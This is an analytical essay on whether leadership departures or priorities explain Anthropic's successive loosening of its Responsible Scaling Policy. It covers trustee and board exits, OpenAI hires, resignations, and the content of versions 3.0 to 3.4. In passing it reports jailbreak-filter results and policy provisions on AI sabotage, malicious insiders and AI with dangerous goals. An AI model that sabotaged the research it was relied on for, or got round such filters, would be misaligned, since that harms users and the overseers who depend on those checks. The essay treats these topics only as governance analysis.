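Kaplan's first eight months as RSO contain evidence for both sides. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic delayed nothing, but it installed expensive ASL-3 protections before releasing Claude Opus 4. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. An RSO with no other job might have opposed the narrower standard, or might have agreed that theft by insiders added little risk. Anthropic has never had such an RSO, so we can't compare Kaplan's record with one.

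### Who drafts the policy

In October 2024 Anthropic also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams that had to improve the policy and comply with it. According to the advertisement, this person would lead a team working on tests, protections against misuse, risk management and drafting the policy, and would make "key recommendations to leadership".

This post came with no formal vote on amendments, but the person who writes the first draft can influence which options the executives consider. If the draft offers a choice between a six-month and a nine-month testing interval, a three-month interval can be excluded without anyone arguing against it. A drafter can also preserve a requirement by finding a way to make it workable, which may be more useful than voting against its removal.

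Anthropic does not seem to have announced who got the job, or whether it filled the post under that title. It did confirm to Mathews and Goldman that Holden Karnofsky, who joined in January 2025, was working on the policy and reporting to Kaplan. His title was "member of technical staff".

The identity of the RSO in late 2026 is only a little clearer. NeuronFeed's profile still listed Kaplan as RSO in mid-2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor. Version 3.4 requires the company to have an RSO but does not name one. This makes the departure explanation harder to test. If Anthropic changed its RSO without announcing it, outsiders could miss that one of the two leaders who propose every revision had left the post.

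### Who came from OpenAI

The arrivals differed a great deal in their work and in how recently they had been at OpenAI.

| Person | Earlier role at OpenAI | Joined Anthropic | Work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Co-leads alignment research |
| John Schulman | Co-founder | August 2024, left by February 2025 | Alignment and technical research |
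| Durk Kingma | Co-founder, left in 2018 | October 2024 | Research |
| Holden Karnofsky | Director, 2017 to 2021 | January 2025 | The Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Andrea Vallone | Led research on ChatGPT's responses to distressed users | January 2026 | Alignment research |
| Zoë Hitzig | Studied social and economic effects of AI | 2026 | Economics |

Leike announced his move to Anthropic on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI, publicly criticizing its priorities. He would continue much of his earlier research, including work on how people can supervise an AI system whose work they can't fully check. In his old team's best-known experiment, researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model. If people could similarly supervise systems more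 capable than themselves, it would be safer to let AI do AI research. At least two other members of the Superalignment team, Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov, also went to Anthropic.

Schulman took over scientific leadership of OpenAI's alignment work after Leike left. He announced on 5 August 2024 that he was joining Anthropic to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he wasn't leaving because OpenAI lacked support for alignment research, and described its leaders as committed to it. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months, then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati.

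Kingma hardly counts as an arrival from OpenAI, since he left for Google in 2018 and spent six years there. He announced his move to Anthropic on 1 October 2024, saying that its approach to developing AI matched his own beliefs. The policy was rewritten two weeks later, so he can't have had much part in it.

The later hires had even less to do with the policy. Vallone joined Leike's team, and Anthropic hired Hitzig to connect its economics research to model training and development. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also come from OpenAI. These hires show that Anthropic attracted people who cared about the effects of AI, but they are weak evidence about who could have stopped a revision.

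An earlier group from OpenAI had far more authority. According to *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart published by The Information, all seven of Anthropic's founders, including both known RSOs, left OpenAI in 2020. Mathews and Goldman report that the Amodeis and others left partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research, the kind of shift in priorities that Leike later described. In 2024, four years after the founders left OpenAI, Anthropic loosened its own policy while founders held the posts of chief executive and RSO.

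This weakens the departure explanation more than anything about Leike does, because it suggests that people with a proven concern for safety will sometimes loosen a safety policy when they are responsible for a company. The founders may have changed by 2024, after raising billions of dollars and building a business, but departures would not explain a change in people who stayed.

### Influence without a vote

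None of the researchers hired in 2024 is on record as chief executive, RSO, director or trustee, so none had a formal say over amendments. Leike led a safety team, so his resignation would count as a leadership exit, but he could not veto a change to the policy.

Palazzolo's chart lists 64 people with power at Anthropic, including directors and trustees. Many of them must be able to influence the policy without a formal role in changing it. A respected researcher can tell Kaplan that a test is misleading, or persuade colleagues that a proposed change is dangerous. Version 2.0 required the company to show some staff nearly complete versions of its assessments. In version 3.4 Anthropic went further and promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, or roughly 7 percent of a workforce of 3,000. These employees can object to a judgement, but the company doesn't have to change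 it.

Leike had unusually strong informal influence because he had already resigned from one company and criticised it publicly, and Anthropic's leaders knew he might do the same to them. He may have had something like a veto over changes he considered unacceptable, though perhaps not over every change he disliked.

His research also helped Anthropic apply the policy. In early 2025 the company published a paper, co-written by Leike and Kaplan, on the research behind the misuse filters it later used for Claude Opus 4. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around Claude's protections, the filters reduced the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also required about 24 percent more computing power. Filters like these made it easier for Anthropic to meet the ASL-3 rules on misuse, which gave it less reason to weaken those rules.

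A safety researcher can therefore help keep a rule in place without arguing about its wording. If nobody had built good enough filters, Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or relax the rule. But this kind of research also helps a company release a more dangerous model sooner. Its effect on public safety depends on how well the protections work, and a commitment to do the research doesn't guarantee that they will work well.

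The new researchers' expertise was also more relevant to some parts of the policy than others. Leike's field is closest to the written case about misaligned goals. Anthropic expected in 2024 to require this case, and it tightened the policy in March 2025 by requiring it for AI R&D-4. The May 2025 loosening concerned employees stealing weights, where a security engineer would normally have more authority than an alignment researcher. Two examples are too few to show that the policy grew stricter where Anthropic had hired experts. No published evidence shows that Leike proposed the stricter requirement, and the company already had many alignment researchers before he came.

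Neither Leike nor the other two prominent hires of 2024 seem to have publicly opposed any of the revisions made while they worked at Anthropic. Their silence could mean that they approved, that they considered the changes minor, or that they preferred to argue inside the company. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If it kept that promise, such an agreement can't explain their silence, though loyalty or a wish to remain influential still could.

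### What the timing can show

Leike had been at Anthropic for 140 days when the October 2024 rewrite took effect, and he was still there for both revisions in 2025. The loosening continued after the company had hired one of the best-known critics of OpenAI's safety culture, which shows that hiring prominent safety researchers is not enough to prevent it.

Anthropic made no revisions to the policy between September 2023 and Leike's arrival, so every loosening came after he joined, and there is no earlier rate of loosening to compare with the later one. The timing therefore doesn't show that the hires made no difference. It would be the same if Leike had prevented many worse changes, if he had supported every change that was made, or if nobody had asked his opinion.

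Schulman's exit is a similarly poor test of the departure explanation. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance less than two months after he left, but the much larger rewrite had taken effect while he was there. He had no known role in deciding either change, and Anthropic had the same chief executive and RSO for both revisions.

The largest gap in the evidence is the loosenings that safety staff prevented in private. Suppose, with invented numbers, that executives at one company consider ten loosenings and safety staff talk them out of six. At another company, executives consider four and nobody objects. Both companies publish four loosenings, although safety staff changed the outcome only at the first. If the objectors then left, that company's next revision might contain all ten.

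Anthropic's changelogs compare each version of the policy only with the one before, so they omit any proposal that staff defeated. Earlier drafts and the Trust's comments would show at least some of what the company considered and rejected. They would be more useful than knowing more about who joined Anthropic, because they could show whether Leike or anyone else had prevented a loosening that the executives wanted.

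## Who left Anthropic, and when

Outsiders can see most of the important departures from Anthropic, though not which proposals its safety staff defeated. The company has kept its technical staff better than its main rivals have, and all seven founders are still there. But between December 2023 and May 2024, its oversight bodies lost two trustees and a director who knew a great deal about AI policy and safety. The Board approved the October 2024 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy without them.

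### How many people leave

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11 percent of its new employees a year (1 − √0.8) and OpenAI about 18 percent.

SignalFire took its dates from LinkedIn profiles, which people don't always keep up to date. The group was also small. It included only people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to Jackson (2025) in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, and Palazzolo puts the whole company at roughly 300 employees in December 2023. If the group had 200 members, the two-point lead over DeepMind would be four people. Everyone in the group joined before the first RSP existed. SignalFire's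 next report (2026) gave no newer figure for Anthropic.

Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the careers of technical staff, tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 for each one it lost, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

A fast-growing company does well on this ratio because it has to hire a lot even if nobody leaves. Zeki also estimated that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152 percent a year and OpenAI's by 97 percent. Suppose both companies grew at those rates in 2025 and began the year with 100 people each. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, a net gain of 21, so adding 152 people would mean about 7 departures. OpenAI's net gain was 4.7 people per departure, so adding 97 would mean about 21 departures.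 On these assumptions, Anthropic still lost far fewer people, but the gap is smaller than the one between the raw ratios.

Turnover was therefore low, at least among technical staff. But Zeki left out managers and executives, and SignalFire counted a recruiter the same as a head of safety, so neither figure shows whether the people with authority over the policy stayed.

### The founders

No founder is known to have left Anthropic by early December 2026. Anthropic's October 2026 share-sale filing gives control of the founders' votes to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026). A month later, The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) still described seven former OpenAI employees as leading the company. OpenAI, by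 contrast, lost two of its co-founders, Sutskever and Schulman, within three months in 2024.

Ben Mann has not left Anthropic, although the filing's list omits him. He still co-leads Labs, the company's experimental arm, and a spokesperson said his role hadn't changed. Mann came from OpenAI with the others and has been at Anthropic since it began in January 2021. People often call him a co-founder, but Dario Amodei was already speaking of seven co-founders in 2024.

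Under the new ownership structure, the exit of a few founders might strengthen outside oversight. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust taking over once enough of them have left. The founders can presumably delay that handover, since they can name successors confidentially under the filing. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

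### The Trust and the Board

The Trust began with five members. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, stepped down in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

These are ordinary reasons, and neither man is known to have objected to a change in the RSP. But they were the trustees who knew most about AI. The remaining three, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, all ran charities, two of them in global health. The Trust didn't add anyone until Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined in June 2025. When Anthropic consulted the Trust about the October 2024 rewrite and the two revisions of 2025, no trustee's main expertise was in AI.

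Luke Muehlhauser's exit from the Board is more relevant to whether departures explain weaker safety policies, because directors vote on policy revisions. Muehlhauser worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had previously run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. He stepped down in late May 2024, when the Trust appointed Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, as a director. Anthropic said Muehlhauser wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy.

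About four and a half months later, the Board approved version 2.0, which loosened the policy overall. Only the Board had a veto under version 1.0, so a Board seat mattered even more then than it did later. This is the best evidence from before 2026 that departures explain Anthropic's weaker safety policies.

It is still fairly weak evidence. Muehlhauser had one vote and would have needed other directors' votes to stop the rewrite. The Trust chose the new director, so the executives didn't use the opening to install an ally. Nobody has shown that Muehlhauser would have voted against the rewrite, and someone who knew the field well might have agreed with Anthropic that the old testing schedule was unworkable.

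### Mrinank Sharma

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team and was the first author of its 2025 paper on misuse filters. His last day was 9 February 2026, fifteen days before version 3.0 took effect. His departure counts as a leadership exit because he headed a safety team, although he had no formal say over the policy.

He explained his decision in a letter to colleagues, which he also posted online. According to Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, he wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of connected crises. *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he wanted work that better reflected his values. He planned to take a poetry degree, concentrate on writing and move back to Britain.

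In one passage, Sharma wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". NDTV, which quoted the passage, reported that people online linked it to the company's push to release products quickly. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 days before.

Sharma didn't make that connection. He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself, named no decision he opposed, and did not mention the RSP. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026), an opinion article, described the letter as a lament rather than an accusation, which seems right. A critic can fairly cite the letter as evidence of pressure inside Anthropic, but it contains nothing about who wanted to weaken the policy or who resisted.

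### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon was much more openly critical when he resigned on 8 September 2026. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said he was leaving the industry. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

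According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies shouldn't decide on their own to build such powerful systems. He did not call the safety work fake. He was not on the safety staff and had no authority over the policy, so his resignation isn't a leadership exit. Anthropic did not revise the policy in the two months after he resigned.

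The replies from people who stayed are more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reported.

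A head of safety can say publicly that the company has no solution to its central problem and still keep the job. Stanciuc suggested that Coxon and Hubinger both faced the familiar argument about less careful rivals, and that only Hubinger found it a good enough reason to stay. Someone who stays for that reason might also accept a looser policy.

### Comparing exits with revisions

The next table lists these departures alongside the four revisions from version 2.0 to version 3.0. It includes Schulman, who left in February 2025, as an example of a prominent researcher without authority. It covers only well-known departures and leaves out any turnover among the trustees after 2024, so "none known" does not mean nobody left.

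| Revision | Up to 3 months before | 3 to 6 months before | 6 to 12 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | None known | Muehlhauser (vote); Christiano (advice), close to the six-month line | Matheny (advice) |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Schulman (no formal role) | None known | Muehlhauser (vote); Christiano (advice) |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None known | Schulman (no formal role) | Muehlhauser (vote) |
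| 3.0, February 2026 | Sharma (head of a safety team, no vote) | None known | None known |

How many of the four revisions followed an exit? It depends on the length of the window and on who counts.

| Who counts | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a vote or a right to propose changes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All leadership exits | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Leadership exits and Schulman | 2 | 4 | 4 |

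The departure explanation fits all of the revisions or none, depending on these choices. Muehlhauser's exit alone accounts for the 3 in the top row, so it does not represent three separate pieces of evidence.

A longer window before a revision is also more likely to include an exit by chance. Anthropic had four known leadership exits in the 29 months between the first policy and version 3.0, or about 1.6 a year. If exits happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a window of *t* years is 1 − e^(−1.6*t*). That is 33 percent for three months, 55 percent for six and 80 percent for twelve. About 1.3, 2.2 and 3.2 of the four revisions would therefore follow an exit within those windows by chance. The actual numbers are 1, 2 and 4. Exits were hardly more common before revisions than at other times, though four revisions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

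The right window also depends on the person's job. A director votes at the end of the process, so one who leaves the day before the vote loses all formal influence over the revision. The head of a safety team has the most influence during drafting. Anthropic can hardly have written version 3.0, a completely new policy, in the fifteen days after Sharma left, so he probably had months to object. Muehlhauser left much longer before version 2.0, but his absence could have mattered more.

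A policy revision can also cause a departure. Anyone senior enough to influence a revision is likely to hear about it early, and may leave because they dislike it or expect to lose the argument. Sharma could have seen a draft of the 2026 rewrite and decided to go. The new policy would then have helped cause the exit, which fits the priorities explanation better than the departure explanation. Nothing Sharma published shows that this happened, but if it did, one would expect a short gap between the exit and the revision.

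### Loyalty and money

Dario Amodei has credited Anthropic's mission for its ability to keep staff, according to AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits ‘Mission’ for Staff Retention*. If he is right, employees who still disagree after losing an argument may well stay, because they believe in the mission and think the company would be worse without them.

Leaving could also be very expensive. The company was worth $60 billion in January 2025, and by the time Sharma left, it was in talks that would value it at $350 billion. Shares worth $1 million at the first valuation would have been worth about $5.8 million at the second, ignoring dilution from new shares. Employees normally receive their shares gradually over several years and lose any they have not yet received if they quit.

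Anthropic's leaders reportedly also worried, before the share sale, that employees might put money ahead of the mission (Fore, 2026). The leaders themselves had even more money at stake. At the offering price, each of the seven founders was worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*.

Money can't fully explain the low turnover. OpenAI's staff also held shares in a company whose value was rising quickly, but they left more often. Loyalty, better working conditions or a lack of attractive alternatives must also have made some difference.

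Some of the people who stayed also spoke out. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Mann signed it too. But the letter was about the whole industry, as were most of Hubinger's and Marks's remarks, and none of them publicly opposed a particular revision of the RSP. Low turnover suggests that few people thought the revisions were worth resigning over, but it is weak evidence of how many argued against them and lost.

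The November 2026 share sale should make these explanations easier to tell apart. If money was keeping dissatisfied safety staff at Anthropic, more of them should leave once they can freely sell their shares. If most stay, loyalty or real agreement becomes more likely.

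## Safety staff who stayed and led the 2026 rewrite

Holden Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0, the revision that loosened Anthropic's policy the most. In 2023 he had worked with METR to develop the basic idea of a responsible scaling policy. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, thirteen months before version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Mrinank Sharma's departure, fifteen days before that date, did not put Karnofsky in charge of the draft.

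### From a promise to a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) came nine months after its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and dropped the company's "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version lists the protections Anthropic plans to have whatever other developers do. It separately lists stronger protections that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs but says it cannot commit to following on its own.

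| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Helping expert teams make new kinds of such weapons | Similar protections for more uses, and advice to governments | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with security at about RAND level 4 |
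| Sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily | Report on the system's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that it won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating or greatly speeding up research | Security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, reviewed Risk Reports | Strong arguments covering states, malicious insiders and AI with dangerous goals |

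RAND's security level 4, the second highest, would protect a model's weights against theft by states. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, and its security can stop criminals but not a hostile state. Under version 2.2, the company couldn't train or release the model until it improved its security, unless it used the competitor footnote from 2024. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead if it publishes the shortfall and explains why the benefits justify the risk.

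Williams and Freund call this a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also dropped the threshold for AI that can replace a junior researcher and the written case about misaligned goals that it required. Two weeks earlier, the company had admitted that this threshold was becoming hard to rule out. Risk Reports may cover some of the same material. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of dangers without explanation.

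The industry recommendations include protection against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic had excluded insiders with access to the weights from its own security standard in May 2025. It evidently still thought such protection would matter for more capable models, but it no longer promised to provide it.

Anthropic kept the protections it already had, as Williams and Freund stress. It loosened its commitments for future models, for which the old promise would have been hardest to keep.

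### Risk Reports, goals and conditions

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model, and models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks. For each danger, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also discuss whether it meets its own recommendations to the industry and explain why it thinks the benefits are worth the risk.

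This tightens the policy because an AI system can sabotage research or help a dishonest employee before any customer has used it. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that reported on internal models in such a structured way. Anthropic must also admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

Outside review was less certain, because Version 3.0 required it only if a Risk Report both covered a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and omitted information that an outside researcher would need. No model met that description in February 2026, so Anthropic could at first have avoided outside review entirely, though it said it was already running trials of it. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

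Anthropic calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap ambitious but not "hard commitments". One goal was for the company to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a goal can work without a penalty for missing it. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and Williams and Freund would have liked firmer promises, such as a minimum number of staff.

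Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their safety and delay if necessary.
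- If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race against at least one careless rival. A company is probably most tempted to cut corners in that situation, which the original promise had covered.

### Karnofsky's case against the old rules

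In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky took "significant responsibility" for the change and wrote that he had pushed for it for about a year, so he must have started soon after he joined full-time. He was "affirmatively excited" about most of the rewrite, while many people apparently accepted it with regret.

Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked best against jailbreaks. Protecting against them meant building filters into Anthropic's products, keeping their running costs low, dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, deciding who deserved an exemption, and getting partner companies to run them too. This work was split among departments with different priorities. The policy made protection against jailbreaks a public, official goal, so staff could insist on it. Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved the same level of protection,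 but he was unsure whether it justified all the effort.

Karnofsky had more doubts about security. Some employees thought the ASL-3 standard required the company to stop even a skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders, and he believed the company probably met that weaker requirement even without its limits on outgoing data, which had taken a great deal of work. He worried that this focus on the weights had taken attention from many dull but useful improvements.

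Anthropic had said that protection against insiders with access, which the May 2025 revision excluded, was unnecessary. Karnofsky's account suggests that the company also couldn't have provided it without delaying Claude Opus 4. This makes pressure to avoid a delay a somewhat more likely reason for the exclusion.

His strongest complaint was about the levels above ASL-3. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the company would then need to protect those models against states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect was similar. Staff could either gamble on projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

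He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but his account is first-hand evidence for the perverse incentive that Williams and Freund described.

Karnofsky concluded that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He said he would run a faster five kilometres if he was trying to beat his own record rather than the world record. Under the new policy, failure would mean embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. He thought this would still motivate people strongly, though less than the threat of having to stop training.

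He also said that waiting to change the old promise until it was about to stop Anthropic would have looked more like a race to the bottom, and that this moment might come soon.

### A design flaw or a competitive one?

Karnofsky said the rewrite was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws. Jared Kaplan, speaking to *Time*, cited competition from rivals "blazing ahead". Anthropic gave three official reasons: test results were too ambiguous to persuade others of the danger, governments had become less interested in regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone.

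Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter. By the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available. Karnofsky feared that if Anthropic stopped on such ambiguous evidence, others would think it was raising a false alarm.

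The main flaw Karnofsky described was that the rule might have forced Anthropic to pause for a long time, which is what it was written to do. That is a flaw only if a pause by one company does more harm than good, which depends mostly on what its competitors do. Karnofsky accepted that slowing down might be right if other developers could be relied on to do the same. Much of his argument that the rewrite was a correction is therefore about competitive pressure.

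The distorted risk assessments are a separate problem, because an evaluator may be reluctant to report bad news even at a company with no rivals. Anthropic could have addressed this by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, while keeping the duty to stop. It moved some way towards outside review but dropped the duty. The test used for earlier revisions was whether a correction served the old purpose by better means. Risk Reports meet that test as a way to inform the public about danger, but not as a way to prevent the company from creating it.

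Karnofsky also has a conflict of interest. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so the rules he drafted would have barred him from serving as an outside reviewer. His argument may still be right, and some of what he admitted was unflattering to the company, but outsiders can't independently check his account of the pressure on staff.

### Who thought the promise was binding

Critics of the rewrite said Anthropic employees had told them repeatedly and explicitly that the policy was binding. Some argued that people had chosen their careers partly on that understanding. They also objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the rule whenever its leaders decide a pause is a bad idea.

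Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for how easy it had been to get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". But he said a substantial voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. He had wanted to give companies a reason to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. The text METR published in 2023 allowed for an escape clause, under which a company that went ahead because of reckless rivals would openly say that doing so was no longer safe.

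Both accounts can be true. A person who helped design such policies could see them as a route to regulation, while employees at Anthropic understood its policy as a promise. The policy's wording supported the employees' reading, at least until October 2024, when Anthropic added the competitor footnote, which few people seem to have noticed.

Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, so they worried less about losing the promise to pause. They still saw two drawbacks. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards used to mean publicly breaking a commitment, which would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have been a believable sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubted that a Risk Report could have the same effect if Anthropic used it to call the risk unacceptable and then justify the release anyway.

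Even so, they thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep one that Anthropic wouldn't honour. That is reasonable if Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway. But if there was even a modest chance that Anthropic would have kept the promise, the company gave up something that more transparency can't fully replace.

### Four smaller revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers all four revisions, which together strengthened some parts of the policy and weakened others.

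| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Doubling the pace of progress refers to AI abilities, not researchers' productivity | Mostly a clarification |
| 3.1 | Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it | Neither |
| 3.2 | The Trust can demand outside review, approves the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Tightening |
| 3.3 | For new kinds of weapons, a model must replace scarce experts, but the weapon need only match COVID-19 rather than far exceed it | Mixed |
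| 3.4 | The research threshold requires overall progress to speed up | Probably a loosening |
| 3.4 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff | Loosening |
| 3.4 | Public Risk Reports must show where Anthropic removed material | Tightening |
| 3.4 | Risk Reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Loosening |

The Trust's new powers partly filled a gap in version 3.0, since Anthropic could no longer avoid outside review simply by concluding that its models weren't capable enough. The new limit on internal readers weakened scrutiny by staff. All regular staff still receive a lightly redacted report, but Anthropic can now withhold information from most of them even if it matters to the assessment. The company introduced the limit to protect highly sensitive material as it grew.

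Anthropic had trouble defining the research threshold. Under the current definition, AI crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that probably comes from automation. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, a doubled pace means about 81-fold growth (9²) in that year.

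Suppose slower growth in computing power halves the pace of progress, and AI systems doing research then double it. The overall pace is unchanged, so the threshold would not be crossed under this test, even though AI is responsible for half of the progress. Anthropic said it wanted to detect AI improvement that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, which a steady pace doesn't show. That aim is sensible, but the test could miss a growing dependence on AI while other sources of progress slow down.

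### Amodei's defence

On 19 October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over a bill it had drafted. He had included version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy in a list of nine reasons to doubt the company. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled some things better, but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

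Amodei's best example was Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had the first Mythos model in February 2026, the month it dropped the old promise, but didn't make the models generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

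The delay shows that Anthropic could still hold back a valuable model without the promise. But Amodei also said that his strategy of setting an example for the industry depends on staying at the frontier. A company with that strategy can give up part of a lead, but it will find it much harder to accept a delay that puts it well behind. The old promise could have required such a delay. Mowshowitz, who credited Anthropic with real sacrifices, thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of the nine cases.

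### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a 10 November 2026 amendment to its share-sale prospectus, said it had determined that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the current definition includes acceleration that Anthropic only expects.

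The announcement came 259 days after version 3.0 took effect. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress needed at least ASL-4 security, the level meant to stop attacks by states. The comparison is only rough, because Anthropic has since changed the definition and its conclusion concerned future models. But the old promise would probably have started to constrain the company's next models around this time, as Karnofsky had feared. As in 2025, Anthropic had loosened a rule before it became hard to follow.

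Under version 3.4, Anthropic doesn't have to stop. It must carry out its own plans for this threshold, and outside experts must review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model above it. The promises to delay apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors have strong safety measures.

The episode also supports part of Karnofsky's argument. He had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about danger if the conclusion didn't force it to stop, and Anthropic then announced that it had met a threshold before any current model clearly had. The timing weakens this evidence, because a company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, whatever its safety policy requires.

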